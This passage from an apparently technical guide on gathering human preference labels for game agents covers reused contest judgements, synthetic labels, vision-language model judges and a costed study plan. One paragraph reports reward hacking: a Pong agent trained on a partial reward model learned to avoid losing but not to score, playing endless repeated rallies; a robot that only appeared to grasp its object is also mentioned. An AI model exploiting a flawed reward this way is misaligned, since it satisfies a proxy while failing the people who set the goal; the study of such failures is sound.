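Later teams can also reuse the 2022 judgements. Milani and colleagues published them, with the recordings, as a fixed leaderboard of 17 players: the top 13 teams, a simple imitation agent, the random agent and the two human experts. A team with a new agent records it in the specified test worlds and has raters compare those recordings with the published ones, so nobody has to judge the old players against each other again.

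In the contest, each player appeared in about 359 comparisons across the four tasks. At that rate, judging 18 players from scratch would take about 3,230 comparisons, while adding one player to the existing 17 takes about 359, or 32 hours at the contest's average speed. A team can also stop earlier if it accepts a less certain skill estimate. Under TrueSkill's standard settings, a new player that always faces established opponents of equal skill needs roughly 115 comparisons per task to bring the estimate's standard deviation down to 0.7, and about 60 to bring it down to 1. Both figures ignore draws and assume that the player's skill doesn't change.

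Evenly matched opponents may be hard to find, however. GoUp, the best team in the pool, has an overall normalised score of 0.73, and the weaker of the two human experts has 2.17. A new agent that falls between them will beat nearly every other agent and lose to the humans, so it is hard to place precisely from those results. Two new agents in this gap should be compared directly with each other.

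The new raters may also judge differently from the old ones. A team can check this by having the new raters rejudge some of the published pairs before they see the new agent. The benchmark's rules also limit agents to the images on screen, forbid teams from modifying the environments, and require human raters to do the final evaluation.

Old judgements become less reliable for training as the agent starts to behave in ways they don't cover. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the judgements at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Old judgements can be used to start training a new reward model, but raters still need to judge the agent's later behaviour.

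### Synthetic labels

Synthetic labels are free once someone has written the rule that produces them. But a rule that fully describes good play could usually serve as the reward itself, without any comparisons, so these labels are most useful for testing a method before paying people to judge clips.

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied agents in Bleeding Edge, a 2020 Xbox game in which two teams of four players fight each other. They looked only at the opening seconds, when a player runs from a starting point to one of three jump pads that launch the player onto the main island. They wanted an agent that always took the same pad.

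The agent first learned by imitation from 9,875 hours of recorded human play, and then from 300 successful runs to the pads. After that, it reached one of the three pads in 89% of attempts, but its runs were spread across all three. A program then ranked runs to the chosen pad highest, runs to another pad next and runs that reached no pad last. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher.

With only about 100 of these comparisons, the reward model ordered more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly. The researchers had built it on the agent's own network, which had already learned to interpret the game's images. Reward models that started from random image features did worse at every number of comparisons. For the right-hand pad, one of these fell to about 20% accuracy with more comparisons, possibly because it had learned to favour short runs from one starting point. Where recordings of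 human play are plentiful, starting from a trained network may save more labels than any method of selecting pairs.

Jelley and colleagues then trained the agent on the reward model's scores. It learned to take the left pad consistently with reward models based on 100 to 500,000 comparisons, though more comparisons generally helped. It reached the right pad only about 40% of the time after a day of training. More labels would not have solved this, because only 1% of the earlier runs that reached the right pad had begun at the starting points on the right. From there, the agent almost never did what the reward model was supposed to reward. The researchers fixed the problem by first having the agent imitate the highest-scoring fifth of its earlier runs.

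The paper estimates that a person could label 100 comparisons for this task in less than an hour, but warns that most games will need feedback from a real person, such as a game designer, which may add noise. Its program could also distinguish a 10.1-second run from a 10.2-second one, a pair most raters would call a draw. The time estimate is therefore plausible for pairs where the runs end at different pads, but optimistic for the rest.

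Jelley and colleagues also suggest having people rank several recordings at once. Ranking five gives ten pairwise comparisons, which they count as a fourfold gain per recording watched. But as with rankings of text answers, some comparisons follow from others, so the gain is at most 2.8-fold. They warn that the extra mental effort may add noise, which would reduce the gain further.

#### Accurate labels for the wrong question

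The team NotYourRL, which came third in the 2021 Minecraft contest, shows how synthetic labels can fail. According to Shah and colleagues, the team had planned to train a reward model on human preferences but ran short of time, so it labelled clips automatically with three rules:

- A clip of a human demonstration beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A clip from later in an attempt beats an earlier one, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

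The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, yet training on its output did not visibly improve the agent. The team instead submitted an agent trained only by imitation. Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but didn't contain enough information about the task.

A reward model could satisfy the first two rules by recognising smooth, purposeful movement, even if it couldn't identify a waterfall. The third rule does compare the agent's clips with each other, but only by time, so it ranks a late clip of an agent stuck in a lake above an early clip of one climbing towards a good spot. The Bleeding Edge rule, by contrast, described the goal itself.

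The accuracy figures from both projects measure agreement with the automatic labels, not with people. Before relying on such a rule, a collector should have a person judge about 100 pairs of the agent's own clips and see how often the rule gives the same answers. Pairs that compare human play with random play are too easy for this check.

If a similar game has a score, synthetic labels can also help set the labelling budget. On the 2017 robot tasks, agents trained on 700 synthetic labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and agents trained on 1,400 did slightly better. Labels beyond that point could have added very little. A trial like this gives a minimum for the number of human labels needed rather than a forecast, because human labels were often less efficient than synthetic ones in 2017, and Metcalf and colleagues found in their walking-robot study that the two kinds can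 lead to different behaviour.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. It can compare two videos using the same written instructions as a human rater, so nobody has to write a rule for each game.

#### Racing in Gran Turismo

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on gameplay in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compare racing agents in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving game. The better agent was the one that came closer to winning races while obeying motorsport rules and showing good sportsmanship. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs from a pool of 100.

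People, who saw only the video, agreed with each other on 78.5% of pairs. The model's choices matched theirs on 74.1% of pairs when it received both the video and the recorded game data, 71.5% with the data alone, and 63.0% with the video alone. Guessing would give about 50%. With so few pairs, the gap between 78.5% and 74.1% could easily be chance, but the drop to 63.0% is hard to dismiss. Someone collecting judgements on a game that doesn't provide this data should therefore expect the video-only result from a model of this kind, though newer models may do better.

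Ma and colleagues also used the model's judgements in training. In each of four rounds, the system trained five agents with different reward functions, the model picked the best one, and a researcher wrote comments on it to guide the next round. All ten final agents kept their collisions and time off the track within limits based on GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, and three finished higher than GT Sophy on average. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits. The model made all the pairwise comparisons, but the few human comments still mattered a great deal.

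#### Progress in thousands of small games

*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge agents in 5,734 independent video games. The model records whether certain events appear in the video, such as a rise in the score, a new area or a victory screen. A fixed rule, rather than the model, then converts these records into one of five levels of progress, from "None" to "Completed".

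Six people judged 60 of the videos without knowing which agent had played. Their answers were within one level of each other in 93.0% of comparisons, and the default model, Qwen3.5-9B, was within one level of a human answer in 90.4%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.624 for the people alone and 0.605 with the model added as a seventh rater.

The percentages make the judges look better than they are because the agents played badly, with average scores below 1 on the 0-to-4 scale in every genre from the larger of the two game collections. A judge that always answered "Minimal", the second-lowest level, would be within one level of everyone who chose any of the lowest three. Alpha is more informative, and it suggests that the model agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other. But progress is easier to define than good play, and the study did not test whether the model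 can tell which of two agents at the same level played better.

The table collects the results for both games studies. The two halves use different measures, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Study and measure | People with each other | Model judge | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, same choice in a pair | 78.5% | GPT-4.1, video and game data | 74.1% |
| | | GPT-4.1, game data only | 71.5% |
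| | | GPT-4.1, video only | 63.0% |
| Varghese and colleagues, within one level of progress | 93.0% | Qwen3.5-27B | 91.6% |
| | | Qwen3.5-9B | 90.4% |
| | | Molmo2-8B | 81.2% |
| | | Gemma-4-31B | 77.3% |

The largest model in the second group did worst, so size is a poor guide for choosing a judge. The main advantage is speed. Varghese and colleagues processed about 277 five-minute videos an hour on one graphics processor. If that processor costs $3 an hour, each video costs about a cent. But their judge received only one frame per second, so it can miss a fall or collision that lasts half a second.

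#### Where model judges fail

*SWE-Game* (2026) tested whether games written by AI coding agents worked as intended, using 1,200 statements about 100 games that people had marked as correct or defective. Programs that ran the games and checked the statements caught 94% of the defects, while a model that watched video caught about 75%. A program is a better choice than a video model when it can read the answer from the game itself, such as whether a door opened.

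How often a model agrees with people also varies by subject. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people on 600 pairs of computer-generated videos, which are not gameplay. The model matched the human majority on 92% of pairs overall, but on only 72% of those that tested procedural knowledge. Judging whether someone built an animal pen properly seems closer to testing procedural knowledge than to judging how attractive a video looks. Matching a majority is easier than matching one rater, because a majority vote contains fewer random errors.

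For robot videos, *R2S-Eval* (2026) has the model describe each recording in a fixed format before it chooses. The description covers smoothness, progress on the task and visible signs of contact and effort. A researcher can check this description against the video, much like the written justifications in the Minecraft contest. It can't reveal anything the camera missed, so the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object would presumably fool a model as easily as a person.

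Milani and colleagues recommend using automated judges for quick feedback during development and having people decide the final ranking. Their dataset is convenient for testing such a judge because it includes 1,914 decisive human comparisons and the videos themselves. But the human judgements have been public since 2023 and a recent model may have been trained on them, so a fair test also needs some new pairs of videos.

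#### How much human work a model can save

A project can combine the two sources by having the model judge every pair and people judge a random sample. It then corrects the model's overall result by the difference between the model and the people on that sample. If the model agrees with a rater on a share *A* of pairs, left and right are equally common, and the model's answers cost nothing, the largest possible reduction in human judgements is

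$$\text{saving} = (2A - 1)^2$$

At 50% agreement, the model does no better than chance and saves no human judgements. The saving is 7% at the 63.0% agreement that GPT-4.1 reached from video alone, 23% at 74.1%, and still only 64% at 90%. A project that skips the human sample saves more, but it cannot measure how far the model's preferences differ from people's.

### A worked plan for one study

Suppose a studio has two versions of an agent for a platform game and wants to know whether people think the new one plays better. It saves the game at randomly chosen moments, has both versions play on from each moment for 30 seconds, and shows raters the two clips side by side. The moments come from many runs, because moments a few seconds apart would give nearly identical pairs of clips. The studio does not select pairs by disagreement, because that would distort the share of wins it wants to measure.

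All the values in this table are assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| How often the new version is truly better, in pairs with a clear winner | 60% |
| Rater errors in those pairs | 10% |
| Draws | 30% of usable answers |
| Rejected or "can't tell" answers | 10% of all answers |
| Clip length and speed | 30 seconds, normal speed |
| Average number of viewings | 1.5 |
| Time to understand the scene and answer | 10 seconds |
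| Share of paid time spent judging | 80% |
| Raters | 6, with 30 minutes of paid practice each |
| Pay and commission | $15 an hour plus 20% |
| Set-up | $2,000 |

**Number of pairs.** With a 10% error rate, raters will choose the new version in 58% of decisive comparisons. The studio needs 305 decisive comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the usual 5% significance level. Only 63% of answers will be usable and decisive, so the studio needs 485 pairs and should expect about 131 draws.

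One rater judges each pair, and a second rater judges a random 100 of the pairs to measure agreement. Each of the six raters also judges ten pairs with an obvious answer. That makes 645 judgements in total.

Each judgement takes 10 + 1.5 × 30 = 55 seconds, so the main study needs 12.3 paid hours. Practice adds 3 hours and the pilot adds 2.3, for a total of 17.6 hours. This costs $317 including commission, or $2,317 including commission and set-up.

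In the pilot, two of the six raters judge the same 60 pairs. Their 120 answers test most of the assumptions:

| What the pilot measures | Expected | What to do if it is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 55 seconds | Recalculate the hours and the price |
| Draws | 30% | Clarify when to call a draw, or collect more pairs |
| Agreement when both raters pick a side | 82% | Look at the disagreements and revise the instructions |
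| "Can't tell" and rejected answers | 10% | Lengthen the clips if most are "can't tell" |

The pilot can't test the 60% figure because it will produce only about 40 decisive pairs, which leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The studio has to decide instead what size of improvement would matter to it. If a 55% preference would be enough to release the new version, the study has to be large enough to detect a preference that small.

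The next table shows what happens if one assumption is wrong and the others hold. Hours and cost include practice and the pilot, but not the $2,000 for set-up.

| Change | Pairs needed | Paid hours | Rating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 485 | 17.6 | $317 |
| Draws are 50% instead of 30% | 678 | 21.3 | $383 |
| Raters err in 20% of clear pairs instead of 10% | 862 | 24.8 | $447 |
| The new version is better in 55% of clear pairs instead of 60% | 1,945 | 45.5 | $819 |
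| An answer takes 90 seconds instead of 55 | 485 | 26.9 | $484 |

Even in the most expensive case, rating costs less than half as much as set-up. The studio should keep the recordings and the saved games so that it can compare a third version with the first two without recording those two again.

A study can also run a vision-language model on the same pairs to see whether the model would reduce the number of human judgements needed next time. If the model agrees with raters 74% of the time, a similar study would need about 113 fewer human-judged pairs. With these clips, that would save about $39, which would barely cover an engineer's time to set up the model. If each judgement took as long as a Minecraft comparison, the saving would be about $230.
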